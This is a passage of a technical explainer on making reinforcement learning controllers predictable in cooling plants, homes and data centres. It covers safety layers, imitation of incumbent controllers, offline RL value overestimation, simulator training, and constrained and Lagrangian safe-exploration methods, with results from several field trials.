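# Making reinforcement learning controllers predictable from the first day: safety layers, human override and safe exploration in infrastructure

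## What a learning controller does on its first day, and what predictable behaviour requires

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a method for learning a control rule from experience. The controller acts on a system, receives a number (the reward) that reflects the result, and adjusts its rule so that later actions earn more reward. Engineers have tried RL on cooling plants, heating systems and, mostly in simulation, power grids. Learning by trial and error is awkward in these systems because a conventional controller usually works tolerably well already, and mistakes have consequences from the first hour.

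A chiller plant cools water for a large building's air conditioning. If a learned controller replaces the plant's conventional program (the incumbent controller) and sets the plant's targets every five minutes, it makes 288 decisions and collects 288 new data points on its first day. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller tested on plants of this kind. At each step it read 50 measurements and returned 12 values, some of which were setpoints (targets such as a chilled-water temperature) and the rest commands to switch machines on or off. The facility manager expected it to match the incumbent within a few weeks. Three weeks give about 6,000 data points, most likely from a single season.

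### The parts of a learning controller

The state is the set of measurements the controller reads at a given moment, such as temperatures, water flows and which machines are running. The action is what the controller sends to the plant. In Luo and colleagues' plants, the reward was the negative of the energy the plant used over the following five minutes, so lower consumption gave a higher reward. The policy is the rule that maps the state to an action, and learning means changing the policy. Exploration means trying actions with uncertain effects in order to learn from them.

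RL searches for the policy π with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_{t+1}\right]$$

Here r<sub>t+1</sub> is the reward that follows the action at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) uses γ = 0.98 for the cooling valves of a hotel, also on a five-minute cycle. A reward one hour away is then weighted at 78%, one four hours away at 38%, and one a day away at 0.3%.

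The expectation in the formula is an average over everything that might happen, so a policy with an excellent expected return can still perform very badly on a particular day. The formula also contains no limits. If the reward is minus the energy used, it is highest when the plant is off. Ali and colleagues met a version of this problem, because a bonus for using less energy than a target favours a closed valve while the rooms overheat. They set the bonus to zero. Designers therefore have to state constraints (limits on an action or on a measured quantity) separately and find a way to enforce them.

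### Supervisory and direct control

In supervisory control, RL chooses setpoints and conventional loops reach them, while in direct control RL commands the equipment itself. Luo and colleagues' controller was mainly supervisory. Ali and colleagues built a direct controller, whose action is a valve position between 0 and 100%. So far it has run only in shadow mode, in which the software logs the proposed positions and nobody carries them out.

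Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, divide the field more finely, by where the learned output enters the control system. RL can adjust the settings of an existing loop, replace the loop, work jointly with an optimiser that computes the loop's reference, or choose the setpoint. Replacing the loop is the most demanding role for the learned part, because it needs full authority over the actuator and the reward has to supply all the information that the loop's error signal used to provide. They note that replacement is rarely total in practice, and a conventional layer usually stays underneath to enforce the limits.

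Supervisory control is less risky on the first day because the inner loop still handles the fast regulation. A conventional loop with an integral term typically holds a room to within about 1.1 °C of the setpoint, but it will do this even when the learning controller has chosen a bad setpoint.

The case for RL also depends on how it compares with the alternatives. A PID loop (proportional-integral-derivative control) corrects one measured quantity using its present error, its accumulated error and its rate of change. It is cheap and well understood, and its settings stay fixed between tunings. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly uses a model of the plant to optimise a sequence of future actions, then carries out the first. It can plan ahead within explicit limits without trial and error, provided that somebody supplies a good enough model, and much of the labour goes into that model.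 Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran one controller of each type for a month in the same occupied house in Indiana. They estimated that a new installation elsewhere would take about five days of control work for MPC and two for RL.

### Three demands inside the word "predictable"

A plant owner who asks for a predictable controller may mean that it never violates a constraint, that it never performs much worse than the existing controller, or that operators can anticipate what it will do. People tend to ask for all three at once, but a controller can satisfy one without the others.

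Suppose the chilled water must stay between 5 and 9 °C. The existing controller holds it at 7 °C all day, and the plant uses 10,000 kWh. A learned controller jumps between setpoints of 5.5 and 8.5 °C with no discernible pattern, the chillers work harder to follow, and the plant uses 11,500 kWh. The water stays within its limits, but the owner pays for 15% more energy, and the operator cannot predict at 10:00 what the setpoint will be at 10:05. A controller fixed at 5 °C would be easy to predict but would also waste energy.

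The research literature is clearest about constraints, but their wording matters. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step, from cumulative ones, which limit a sum or an average over time. A cumulative limit on temperature permits a hot hour if the rest of the day is cool enough. That may be fine for an office, but a cumulative limit on load would not protect a transformer that fails above a certain load. The review quotes a 2015 definition of safe RL that joins "reasonable system performance" and safety constraints with an "and/or", so a method can count as safe RL while addressing only one of them. The definition also does not require that an operator be able to anticipate what the controller will do.

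A performance floor requires that, over some period, the learned controller's cost exceed the incumbent's by no more than an agreed margin. The incumbent can be hard to beat. For chilled-water systems without storage, *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026) cites much older work in which a simple control law came close to the optimum. Where that holds, a learned controller can improve little on the incumbent but could do much worse. In the best-known field trials, Google and Trane tested Luo and colleagues' controller at two sites and found energy savings of 9% and 13%, which are also small enough for a few bad weeks to erode.

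There is no agreed measure of how well operators can anticipate a controller's decisions. Ali and colleagues use its distance from the old system, measured as the median and 90th percentile of the gap between the valve positions the two choose, and the share of decisions where that gap is within ten percentage points. This is a sensible proxy for the first weeks, when operators are still used to the old system. But staff could get used to a policy that differs from the old one in a consistent way, and a policy that stays close on average could still baffle them if it departs from the old one at odd moments.

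The RL controller in the Indiana house could plan only heating powers within the equipment's limits, but this did not ensure comfort. It kept the house quite cold on its first day, and an occupant reported discomfort on the second. Over the month, the indoor temperature averaged 18.3 °C, compared with 19.9 °C under the ordinary thermostat schedule and an average preference of 19.5 °C. The predicted share of people dissatisfied with the temperature was 14%, above the 10% that practitioners usually accept. With MPC, the share was just under 10%.

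The same controller did well on energy, saving 20.9% against 18.1% for MPC, but partly because it kept the house colder. When Mulayim and colleagues compared energy use at equal differences between indoor and outdoor temperature, the savings fell to 8.0% for RL and 11.3% for MPC. Neither difference between the controllers was statistically significant. Still, whether the RL controller met its performance floor depends on whether that floor measures energy or comfort, and someone has to decide which before the first day.

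### Why the first days are hardest

A learning controller's early behaviour is hard to predict, most obviously because it has little data from the site. Luo and colleagues had around 10,000 examples from a month of operation, from which their model had to predict energy use and 24 constrained quantities. *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins* (2017) describes a 2007 building controller that started from nothing and overtook conventional controllers only after a couple of simulated years of training. The controller's developers considered random actions unacceptable in a real building, even for short periods. The shortage of data also affects constraints. According to Su and colleagues, some safe RL methods enforce them poorly early in training, which is one reason to train in simulation first.

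Most buildings have records from before the first day, often a great many, but they cover little beyond the existing controller's usual actions. At Luo and colleagues' sites, that controller followed fixed rules, so many actions hardly varied across the whole record. A model trained on such data can predict well without using the actions, and theirs often did. Such a model is unsuitable for control, which requires comparing the effects of different actions. Records can also be misleading. A conventional controller opens the cooling valve when a room is hot, so open valves and hot rooms occur together in the log. Ali and colleagues found that a simulator built by looking up similar past moments reproduced this correlation on some units, as though opening the valve warmed the room.

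Learning also changes the policy while the plant runs. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day. The controller in Indiana updated itself every two hours on the first day and nightly after that. During the first day, the weight it gave to temperature rose from about zero to one. This made the house more comfortable, but it also meant that nobody could have learned from the first morning how the controller would behave later. Most of its parameters were still changing when the month ended. One had drifted to a value implying that sunshine cools the house, and Mulayim and colleagues had no clear explanation for another that went to zero, so the occupants had little chance of foreseeing such changes.

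That controller did no deliberate exploration. It took the action that looked best under its current estimates, but the estimates were wrong, so banning random actions is not enough to make the first day predictable. Ali and colleagues saw a larger drift when they replayed sixty days of hotel data through an early version of their nightly learner, whose policy moved 49 to 90 percentage points away from the existing controller's valve positions. They have since added terms that keep each night's policy close to an earlier one, but have not yet reported the results of the live trial.

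### One action on its way through the plant

The remedies for these problems act at different points in a control decision. Suppose it is 10:00 and the chilled-water setpoint is 7.0 °C. The policy reads the state and proposes 8.5 °C, since warmer water costs less to produce. The policy's behaviour depends on how it was developed before the first day, for example by offline RL (learning from recorded operating data without acting on the plant), by imitating the incumbent, or by training in a simulator. If the proposal is an experiment, a limit on exploration also applies at this point, restricting how often or how far the controller may depart from known actions.

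The proposal then goes to the safety layer, a term for any component outside the policy that checks its actions and can change or refuse them. A shield would look up whether 8.5 °C is allowed in the current state, based on an advance analysis of a finite model of the plant. A safety filter would predict that 8.5 °C would push the warmest zone of the building past its limit within the hour, and substitute the nearest setpoint it predicts to be safe, say 8.0 °C.

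The building management system, the site's ordinary control computer, receives a setpoint of 8.0 °C and applies its own checks. If it limits changes to half a degree per step, it passes on 7.5 °C. This system is also a natural place for the switch to a fallback controller, the trusted controller that takes over when the learned one is out of action. The chiller's own loop then adjusts the compressor until the water reaches 7.5 °C, and the rest of the equipment responds over minutes or hours. An operator sees a setpoint of 7.5 °C on the screen and can block it or take over the plant by human override. The screen may not show that the policy asked for 8.5 °C or which component changed it, so each added check can make the plant safer but its behaviour harder to understand.

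When the sensors report again at 10:05, the learner has to credit the result either to the action it requested or to the one the plant executed. Ali and colleagues store the executed command. Luo and colleagues treated the management system's corrections as part of the plant, so their model learned what happens when the controller makes a request. That choice is legitimate, but it means the plant changes, from the learner's side, whenever engineers edit the code that carries out its requests, which they did several times during the trials. In Indiana the controller planned heating power, but the thermostat accepted only temperatures in half-degree steps, so the heat pump sometimes drew quite different power than planned. Mulayim and colleagues name this mismatch as one likely source of the odd parameter values.

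## Starting from recorded data, imitation or a simulator

An untrained neural network would send almost arbitrary setpoints to a chiller, so engineers give the controller a usable policy before connecting it. They usually do this by imitating the existing controller, using offline RL or training in a simulator. Each method prevents the crudest mistakes on the plant, but can produce a policy that performs worse in operation than earlier evaluation suggested.

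### Imitating the incumbent

Imitation is a form of curve fitting. Training adjusts the policy to reduce the average squared gap between its actions and the incumbent's:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\lVert a_t-\pi_\theta(s_t)\rVert^2$$

Here a<sub>t</sub> is the action the incumbent took in state s<sub>t</sub>, π<sub>θ</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>) is the action the new policy would take there, θ is the policy's adjustable parameters, and M is the number of recorded examples. The formula contains no reward, so if the incumbent wastes 10% of the plant's energy, a perfect copy wastes 10% too. The owner gets a starting point close to the plant's current performance, with improvement left for later.

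The copy is reliable only in states like those the incumbent visited. Suppose it heats a room slightly too little in the first hour. The room is then a little colder than anything in the record, so the next decision is less reliable and the error can grow. Engineers can miss this when they test the copy against the log, because the recorded states don't depend on the copy's mistakes. An hourly error that looks negligible in that test can add up over a night.

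Imitating a controller and modelling a building also call for different data. A log in which the temperature hardly moves is fine for copying a steady controller, but it shows little about how the building responds to heat. In the Indiana house trial, Mulayim and colleagues trained their MPC on data with night setbacks, which gave a clear temperature step every evening and morning, while the RL controller's training data had mostly constant setpoints. Varying those setpoints on purpose would have produced a better model of the house, but the data would no longer have shown the existing controller's normal behaviour. They chose faithful imitation, knowing the model would be weaker.

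### The house trial in full

Ibex-RL, the RL controller in that house, plans with a simple thermal model of the building and a cost function that weighs temperature deviations against power use. Like MPC, it replans every hour, looking 24 hours ahead. Mulayim and colleagues had meant to use an existing method, Gnu-RL, but found it unworkable in practice and modified it heavily.

Imitation set the starting values of six physical parameters and three cost weights, using hourly data from November 2023. The loss had two parts:

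$$L_{\text{imit}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t}\left(\lVert x_{t+1}-x^{*}_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert u_t-u^{*}_t\rVert^2\right)$$

where x is the indoor temperature, u the heating power, and the starred values are the ones the controller would have planned. Of the two values they tried for λ, 1 and 1,000, Mulayim and colleagues kept 1,000, which weights the copying of power heavily. The resulting error was 0.11 kW in power and 0.64 °C in the next hour's temperature, compared with 0.41 °C for the MPC model. Other settings predicted temperature better but seriously underestimated the effect of switching the heating on.

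The copy matched the recorded power closely but started with a weight of about zero on temperature. This may be because the record was nearly constant and held few examples of the incumbent correcting a cold house. The first day's updates raised that weight, but too late to prevent the first discomfort report.

Throughout, a fixed check blocked any setpoint below 17 °C, for both RL and MPC. This limited how cold the house could get, as intended. But the occupants had asked for 20 °C during the day, so the controller could still choose a setpoint up to three degrees too low. A daytime floor of 19 °C would have protected comfort better but removed much of the room for saving energy.

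Occupants sent two more reports, on 13 and 15 February. Both times the setpoint and the indoor temperature were 18 °C, as the occupants' own schedule specified for that hour, so no safety layer or learning method could have prevented these complaints by following the schedule more closely.

| | Ordinary thermostat schedule | MPC | Ibex-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature (95% interval) | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4) |
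| Energy saved, adjusted for indoor–outdoor difference (95% interval) | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied, average | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied, highest | 21.8% | 24.7% | 29.2% |
| Estimated engineering work for another house | – | 9 days | 6 days |

The intervals in the first row are wide. After filtering, 23 days of data remained for each advanced controller and 65 for the ordinary schedule. The two advanced controllers also ran in different winters, MPC in early 2023 and RL in early 2025, and adjusting for temperature cannot remove every difference between them. Both the wide intervals and the different winters are reasons not to rank the two controllers.

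Mulayim and colleagues report a lower standard deviation in comfort for RL (3.5 percentage points) than for MPC (4.2), yet they describe RL as more variable and suggest continuing learning as one cause. The RL house seems to have been cool fairly consistently, which is perhaps easier for occupants to anticipate, though not more pleasant.

The labour estimates include four days of sensor and software installation for either controller. The actual work took much longer, at about 190 student-days for MPC, including 150 on infrastructure, and 45 for RL, which reused that infrastructure. Failures of outside software or the measurement system then interrupted RL five times, for about seven days in total, and each took between half a day and two days to fix. Even the lower labour estimate is too high for an ordinary house. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that one engineer-day can cost more than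 $1,000, as much as several years of energy savings.

Earlier evidence from homes was limited. The four residential field tests they found lasted 3, 5, 5 and 30 days, or 43 days in total. In three, the policy had trained in a simulator, and in the fourth it learned entirely on site.

### Why untried actions look better than they are

Imitation cannot exceed the incumbent. Offline RL tries to, by estimating how good each action is and preferring the best. The estimate is the action value Q(s,a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. A standard way to learn it is Q-learning, which repeats this update over the recorded steps:

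$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a new one. The new estimate is the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. The step size η sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one.

The problem is the maximum, which is taken over every possible action, including those the incumbent never took. The network can only extrapolate the values of those actions. For example, suppose a plant's log contains only a chilled-water setpoint of 7 °C, and setpoints of 5, 6, 8, 8.5 and 9 °C all have a true value of −100. If the network estimates their values as −110, −104, −100, −96 and −90, it is correct on average, but the maximum is −90, so the next state looks 10 units better than it is.

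The error then spreads to the preceding state, whose value comes out 9.8 too high with γ = 0.98. If each later step added another error of 10, the overestimate would approach γ × 10/(1 − γ), or 490. The estimated value would then be +390, even though the plant's reward is the negative of the energy it uses and so is never positive. Underestimates do much less damage because taking the maximum discards them.

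On a live plant this error tends to correct itself, because the controller tries 9 °C, receives a lower reward than it estimated and reduces its estimate. Offline training provides no such correction, and more passes through the same log can increase the error, because each pass carries the inflated value back into the estimates for earlier states.

Value estimates can have enormous errors where no recorded data constrain them. In one early training run, Ali and colleagues saw an estimate reach −34,000, far more pessimistic than the returns of around −30 they measured in a later replay.

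### Staying close to the data

One remedy is to make departures from the record costly. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, choose the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\alpha}{\overline{|Q|}}\,Q(s,\pi(s))-\lVert\pi(s)-a\rVert^2-\ell(s,\pi(s))\right]$$

The expectation runs over recorded states s and actions a. The first term rewards a high estimated value, divided by the average size of the values to keep its scale stable. The second penalises distance from the recorded action. The last term is particular to the method of Zhan and colleagues and comes up below. The number α sets the balance, and they tried values between 2.5 and 10.

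If a fan speed is scaled from 0 to 1 and the last term is ignored, moving the speed by 0.3 from its recorded value adds a penalty of 0.09. With α = 2.5, the move is worthwhile only if it raises the estimated value by more than 3.6% of the average. With α = 10, the threshold falls to 0.9%. A small α therefore blocks many real improvements, but a large one admits more false ones, and the log alone isn't enough to tell real improvements from false ones.

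Another approach acts on the value estimates. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) deliberately lowers them for actions outside the recorded data, while Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) avoids evaluating such actions during training. Both make the learned controller less likely to choose new actions, and this drawback is greatest where the existing controller varied its actions least. If a fan ran at 60% for a year, staying close to the data means staying near 60%, even if 45% would have been safe and cheaper.

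Zhan and colleagues use physical structure to relax this caution. They train one network to predict how a compressed description of the server room changes over the next step, and another to predict the change in reverse. The two predictions should be equal and opposite. Where they aren't, the model is probably unreliable, so the term ℓ penalises actions that lead to a mismatch. A policy can then move further from the recorded actions where the predictions are consistent. The check is indirect, because two networks trained on the same narrow log could make consistent predictions that are both wrong.

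The closeness term can also measure distance from a starting policy's actions instead of the logged ones, as Ali and colleagues do for their nightly learner. Their penalty is quadratic, so a departure of 20 percentage points incurs four times the penalty of one of 10. This keeps behaviour familiar but also preserves the starting policy's faults. That policy jumps between extreme valve positions on the hotel's fan-coil units, a type of equipment it was not trained on.

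### Offline RL in a working data centre

Zhan and colleagues tested their method in 2024 in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre in China. The policy directly controlled the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units, setting up to 22 values every five minutes. It was trained on about 180,000 records from 20 months of operation in one room and about 140,000 from 15 months in the other. The existing PID loops had rarely changed their settings, so the recorded actions covered a narrow range.

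The operator first let the policy control four of a room's units while PID ran the rest, then six, and finally all 10 or 11. Before any closed-loop test, the team evaluated candidate policies on recorded data and inspected their proposed actions. They also averaged each command with the previous four, which smooths sudden jumps but slows the response to a real change.

The controller ran for more than 2,000 hours in total, and the team reports savings of 14 to 21% with no violation of any safety or operational limit. The savings are in the air-cooling units' energy use relative to that of the servers, and exclude the chillers. In the first room, these units drew about 24 kW under PID and just under 20 kW with the policy in full control, while the servers drew roughly 550 to 580 kW. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly more, which could shift some of the energy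 use to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues checked the chilled-water pumps and the temperature of the incoming water, and both stayed steady.

The largest savings, 21% and 20%, come from short runs in which the policy controlled every unit, for one day in one room and a little over two days in the other. These runs were in the autumn, but the PID periods used for comparison were in May. A better-matched test compared RL and PID on the same four units over two consecutive fortnights. RL used less cooling energy at every level of server load.

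Both controllers kept the cold aisle, the corridor that supplies air to the servers, below its 25 °C limit during those fortnights. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the policy is safer than PID, and 2,000 hours without a violation can rule out only fairly frequent ones. The policy also had no hard temperature limit. Its reward instead included a penalty, which before weighting was ln(1 + exp(T − 25)) for a cold-aisle temperature of T °C. This equals 0.31 one degree below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 one degree above it. Because the penalty rises smoothly, a large enough energy saving could outweigh it even at 26 °C. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that such penalties may not ensure safety under special conditions.

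The operator would not allow riskier methods in the production rooms, so the team compared them on a testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads, with a stricter limit of 22 °C. CQL and an older method called CCA kept energy use down but let the cold aisle overheat. CCA is normally trained in a simulator, but here it was trained only on recorded data, with no term to keep it close to that data. Overestimation should be worst under these conditions.

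CQL's failure is more instructive. CQL guards against overrating unfamiliar actions, but that does not stop it from choosing a familiar action that overheats an aisle. Zhan and colleagues' method had no violations and the best energy efficiency at all three loads, ahead of PID, MPC, IQL and a method designed specifically for safe offline RL. However, they were testing their own method, in short runs on a much simpler plant where the policy chose a single setpoint. The results support the method but do not establish how the others would perform in a full server room.

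### Training in a simulator

A simulator removes the shortage of data. The designer supplies a model of the plant, and the policy learns by trial and error over many simulated seasons. Training maximises expected return in the simulator, so the policy can exploit an error in the model just as it can exploit an inflated value estimate.

Ali and colleagues trained their first controller in the lookup simulator that made open valves appear to warm some rooms. On 26 of 45 units, the simulator also showed lower energy use when the cooling valve opened, although the raw data showed the opposite. They corrected the sign of this relationship, but every remedy that improved the policy also moved it closer to the recorded behaviour, whose results were already in the data. They eventually dropped the simulator.

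Simulators built from physics avoid some of these errors because their equations make heat flow in the right direction. They need not be elaborate. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a trial by Silvestri and colleagues, who trained a policy on a simple thermal model calibrated with measurements from a real building. In simulation, the policy controlled temperature as well as an idealised MPC but used 29% more energy. In the building, over a two-month cooling season, it controlled temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. Because the two comparisons use different baselines, they do not measure how much performance was lost between simulation and building.

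*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained on a detailed model of an occupied house in Madrid. Training covered 200 simulated heating seasons with varying weather and requested temperatures. Every half hour, the policy sets the heat pump's water temperature and opens or closes the underfloor valves. The team installed it in the house without further training and ran it from 24 March to 5 April.

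Rooms mostly stayed within their comfort ranges, though one zone sometimes exceeded its range briefly by less than 1 °C. The water temperature stayed near 34 °C, without abrupt swings. Several rooms often approached or passed their upper limit even with the valves closed, because the sun heated them. Manjavacas and colleagues identify solar gains as one of the main differences between the model and the house.

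The field trial was a mild test because it covered thirteen spring days and none of the coldest months, when the worst simulated violations occurred (up to 2 °C too cold in one bedroom). The claims in the paper's abstract cover comfort and feasibility but not energy saving. The outcome is still good for a first installation. The policy behaved moderately from the start, and the largest known fault in the model did little harm because closed valves were the right response to it.

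Designers can prepare for errors in the model by varying the simulated building during training, a technique called domain randomisation. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulator with 25 adjustable parameters, covering the building, its heat pump and the local PID loop. The policy has to work across many sets of values, which helps when nobody knows the true ones but may reduce performance in the building where it is deployed. Designers must also judge in advance what range of values will include the real building.

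Manjavacas and colleagues ran a related test on an earlier simulated house, worsening its insulation, windows and materials after training the policy. Average comfort violations stayed near 0.1 °C in most cases and reached about 0.5 °C in the worst. Energy use rose in every case, which a check on temperature alone would have missed.

Meta has used simulator training on a larger scale. Its simulator models the building's geometry, materials and equipment, and calculates temperatures, pressures and energy use from the weather, server load and setpoints. During training, the algorithm starts from real historical states, tries different actions in the simulator, and updates the policy towards those with the best results. The policy sets only the supply airflow, while separate control loops handle the temperature and humidity of the supply air.

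Meta began a pilot in one data-centre region in 2021. It reports average reductions of 20% in supply-fan energy and 4% in water use over the next couple of years, with temperatures within specification. These are the company's own figures, published without uncertainty intervals. Meta also plans to use the method in newly commissioned data centres, where it has a clear advantage because a new building has no operating log to imitate or learn from. Without a log, however, nobody can yet check the simulator against that building's measurements.

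Field evidence is still scarce compared with the number of methods. A review by Wang and Hong, cited by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, found that only 11% of RL studies on building control had been implemented in a real building. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that real-world use similarly lags behind research in data-centre cooling.

### Freezing the policy at deployment

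Engineers can stop a policy from learning once it goes live, however it was made, as Manjavacas and colleagues did in Madrid. A frozen policy still responds to changing measurements, but its rule stays the same, so the policy that engineers tested is the one that runs. Operators also have a chance to learn how it behaves. These are strong reasons to freeze a policy that needs to be predictable in its first weeks.

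The drawback of freezing a policy is that its initial errors remain. If Mulayim and colleagues had frozen Ibex-RL after imitation, its weight on temperature would have stayed near zero and the house would probably have remained too cold. Freezing suits a policy that already works, but that is hard to establish without running the policy.

Plants also change. One of Ali and colleagues' hotels used 26% more energy in December 2025 than a year earlier, relative to the peak heat and moisture content of the outdoor air. At the other, the fans were always on in the training record but off in 23% of the fan-coil readings during live operation. A frozen policy cannot adjust to either change. In simulations by Brandi and colleagues, which Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues summarise, both fixed and continually learning controllers saved 5 to 12% of heating energy as weather, occupancy and temperature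 requirements varied. Freezing a policy may therefore reduce savings only slightly when the changes resemble those it has trained for, but a replaced pump or a fouled heat exchanger is a harder case.

Retraining at intervals is a middle option between freezing the policy and letting it learn constantly. Zhan and colleagues' system lets engineers collect new data and update the policy every few months. Ali and colleagues retrain each night, score the new policy on days kept out of training, and keep the old version in case they need to restore it. Before a four-week trial, they set targets that included a median distance of at most five percentage points from the starting policy. Longer intervals leave more time for testing, but the policy stays out of date for longer after conditions change.

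Continued learning also makes communication faults more serious. If a command never reaches the thermostat, a fixed controller loses one action, but a learning controller may also record the command as executed and train on a result the command did not cause, so the fault can affect later actions. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the data for learning.

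## Exploring on the live plant within a limit

When a controller on a live plant overestimates how well a setpoint will perform, it tries the setpoint and soon corrects the estimate. It never tries a setpoint it underestimates, so that estimate stays wrong.

Suppose a plant uses 10,000 kWh a day with chilled water at 7 °C and would use 9,500 kWh at 8 °C, but the controller's model predicts 10,200 kWh at 8 °C. A controller that always takes the action with the best predicted result will stay at 7 °C and waste 500 kWh a day for as long as it runs. A week at 8 °C, long enough to average out some of the weather, would probably reveal the error. If the model turned out to be right, the plant would use an extra 1,400 kWh that week, about three days' worth of the possible saving.

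Warmer water might also overheat a room, which is a harder problem than the effect on energy use, and the controller doesn't know either effect in advance. Theorists measure lost performance as regret, the total reward that the learner gives up compared with the best policy, and count constraint violations, such as an overheated room, separately. For many algorithms, regret grows with the square root of the number of days, so the average daily loss halves when the number of days quadruples.

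### Limiting the expected cost

The usual way to add limits to RL is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write it, in slightly different symbols, as

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_i}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[c_{i,0}+\gamma\,c_{i,1}+\gamma^{2}c_{i,2}+\dots\bigr]\le d_i$$

for each constraint i. Here J(π) is the expected return, c<sub>i,t</sub> is the cost at step t, such as 1 if a room is too hot during those five minutes, and d<sub>i</sub> is the limit on the expected discounted total. Much of the theory drops the discount and adds up the cost over an episode of fixed length, such as a day.

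Suppose the limit is two hot steps a day. A policy complies even if it overheats a room for 200 steps, nearly 17 hours, on one day in a hundred and never on the others, because its expected number of hot steps is two a day.

A limit averaged over days can also be met when individual days exceed it. Suppose a learner overheats the room for 12 steps on each of its first five days and never again that month. The total is 60 hot steps in 30 days, exactly the allowance of two per day. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes how good episodes can cancel out bad ones in this way. A stricter measure counts only the excess on bad days, which here comes to 50 steps. The strictest requirement is that the policy used in every episode meet the limit, but even that limits only the expected number of hot steps.

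Su and colleagues note that most power-system constraints must hold at every instant, though researchers sometimes relax them to cumulative ones so that CMDP methods apply. The relaxation is reasonable for storage planning, where a brief violation does little harm.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, changes the policy in small steps. At each update it estimates how reward and cost would change, then picks the best new policy that meets the estimated limit and stays within a set distance δ of the old one. If sampling errors have already pushed the policy over the limit and no such step can bring it back, the next update ignores reward and only reduces cost. A step can still overshoot, and the proof bounds by how much:

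$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The number ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from taking the new policy's action once and then returning to the old policy. With γ = 0.98 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 346ε. If a hot step costs 1, no policy can cost more than 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50, so the bound is useless once ε exceeds about 0.15. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends this analysis and acknowledges the same weakness when γ is near 1. Neither its bounds nor the original ones include the error from estimating costs from samples.

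CPO did much better in tests than the bound suggests. On simulated robots, it kept the cost close to the limit through most of training. However, Achiam and colleagues tested it only in simulation, and a controller operating at the limit has no margin left.

A fixed penalty for violations is simpler, but its size is hard to choose. On a simulated four-legged robot, a penalty weight of 1 led to huge violations, while a weight of 5 produced a robot that never learned to earn any reward. Lagrangian methods therefore adjust the weight, λ, during training. The policy maximises J(π) − λJ<sub>C</sub>(π), and after each update

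$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\bigr)$$

where α is a step size. The weight rises only after the policy has broken the limit, so early violations are part of how the method learns.

A toy plant with two policies shows the result. The frugal policy has 12 hot steps a day and the cautious one has none, but the frugal one earns 36 more units of reward, so it is chosen whenever λ is below 3. The limit is two hot steps a day, α is 0.1, and λ starts at 0 and is updated once a day. The plant overheats on the first three days while λ climbs to 3, then settles into a cycle of one hot day and five cool ones. This averages exactly two hot steps a day, as the constraint requires, but a room still overheats for an hour every sixth day.

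The oscillation also occurs in real policies, which have more than two options. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the update is integral control, the part of a PID loop that responds to accumulated error. A badly tuned integral controller oscillates in the same way. Adding the proportional and derivative terms damped the oscillation and greatly reduced violations in simulation.

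However, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the instability as a widely recognised problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the update with a more elaborate controller but leaves tests on real systems to future work. Su and colleagues class Lagrangian methods among those that encourage a policy to respect limits without guaranteeing it. These methods seem best suited to training in a simulator, where exceeding a limit harms nobody.

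### Growing a known safe set

SafeOpt starts from settings engineers already know are safe and moves outwards only as far as the data justify. It usually tunes a few fixed numbers, such as a setpoint or control loop gains, rather than a whole policy.

Its model is a Gaussian process, which gives every setting a a predicted value μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a). The deviation is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them. Let g(a) be the safety margin, for instance the number of degrees by which the warmest room stays below its limit. The lower and upper confidence bounds after n tests are

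$$l_n(a)=\mu_n(a)-\beta\sigma_n(a),\qquad u_n(a)=\mu_n(a)+\beta\sigma_n(a)$$

where β sets the degree of caution. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) then lets the safe set S grow by a rule that, for one constraint, reads

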